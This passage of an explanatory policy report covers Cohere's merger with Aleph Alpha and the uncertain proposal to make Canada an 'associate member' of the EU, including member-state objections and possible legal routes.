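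Cohere's combination with Aleph Alpha makes the deal partly European. By 3 November, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada was calling it a merger and reporting that Canada and Germany would both support the company's growth. The investment addresses a weakness that EuroHPC does not, because it supports a company that sells finished models as an alternative to American ones. Cohere will still depend on American chips and compete with American companies that have far more money. Its public shareholders may also have different priorities, with Canada caring most about keeping the headquarters and research in Toronto and Germany about jobs and services at home.

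### Associate membership

Associate EU membership is the largest promise of the autumn and the least defined. Ursula von der Leyen proposed it to the European Parliament on 16 September, with Carney in the chamber (BNN Bloomberg, *What does it mean to be an ‘associate member’ of the EU?*, 2026). She named priority areas, including AI, technology, defence and energy, but did not explain how the status would work (Morgan, *What is an ‘associate member’ of the EU?*, 2026).

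Germany, France, Italy and Greece objected to the term "associate membership" in the draft declaration before the summit, according to a Politico report cited in Xinhua's *What is Canada's EU "associate member"?* (2026). A German government spokesperson welcomed a close partnership but suggested reconsidering the term. Analysts described fears that it would complicate relations with Ukraine, which wants full membership, and with Norway and Switzerland, which have their own arrangements. Two days before the leaders issued their statement, Euronews' *EU removes mention of ‘associate membership’ from Canada declaration* (2026) reported that the EU had removed the term.

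The leaders promised instead to define "an ever-closer association of Canada to the EU", short of membership. In their own words, von der Leyen still spoke of "association without accession", and Prime Minister Carney still wrote of Canada "becoming the European Union's first Associate Member". Carney hopes Canada will reach that status by June 2027, according to Euronews' *Canada aims to become EU's 'associate member' by June 2027* (2026).

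Commentators disagree about how much "associate membership" means. The New Union Post's *Canada's associate membership is a label for a new alliance* (2026) treats it as an informal name for closer cooperation. Popova (2026), in *What Canada’s Associate Membership in the EU Is and Is Not*, expects it to become a real category and sees it as part of a trend that will outlast the current American president. The New Union Post describes the present position better, since the joint statement creates no new status. Whether Popova's forecast comes true depends on what Canada and the EU put in writing next.

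Canada and the EU have yet to say whether Canada would pay into the EU budget, which programmes it could enter, whether it would have to adopt EU rules, and whether Canadians could work more freely in Europe. EU officials described the most interesting idea for technology to Smith before the summit. Canada and the EU would shape policy together in areas including AI, and consult each other as they put it into practice. That could give Canada some influence over rules that its companies have to follow anyway. It could also lead only to regular meetings, which the two sides already have.

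How hard the plan is to carry out will depend on its legal form. The EU treaties allow only European states to apply for membership, but the EU can sign an association agreement with any country, setting out rights and obligations on both sides. Such an agreement needs unanimous support from the member states and the European Parliament's consent, so any of the four governments that objected to the title could block it. If the agreement also covered powers that belong to the member states, each of them would have to ratify it, as with CETA.

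The 2027 summit is supposed to settle the concept and, the officials hope, the mechanics. A political declaration by June is realistic, but a treaty is unlikely to be in force by then, given that the EU's much narrower digital agreement with Singapore took about a year and a half to enter into force after negotiations ended.
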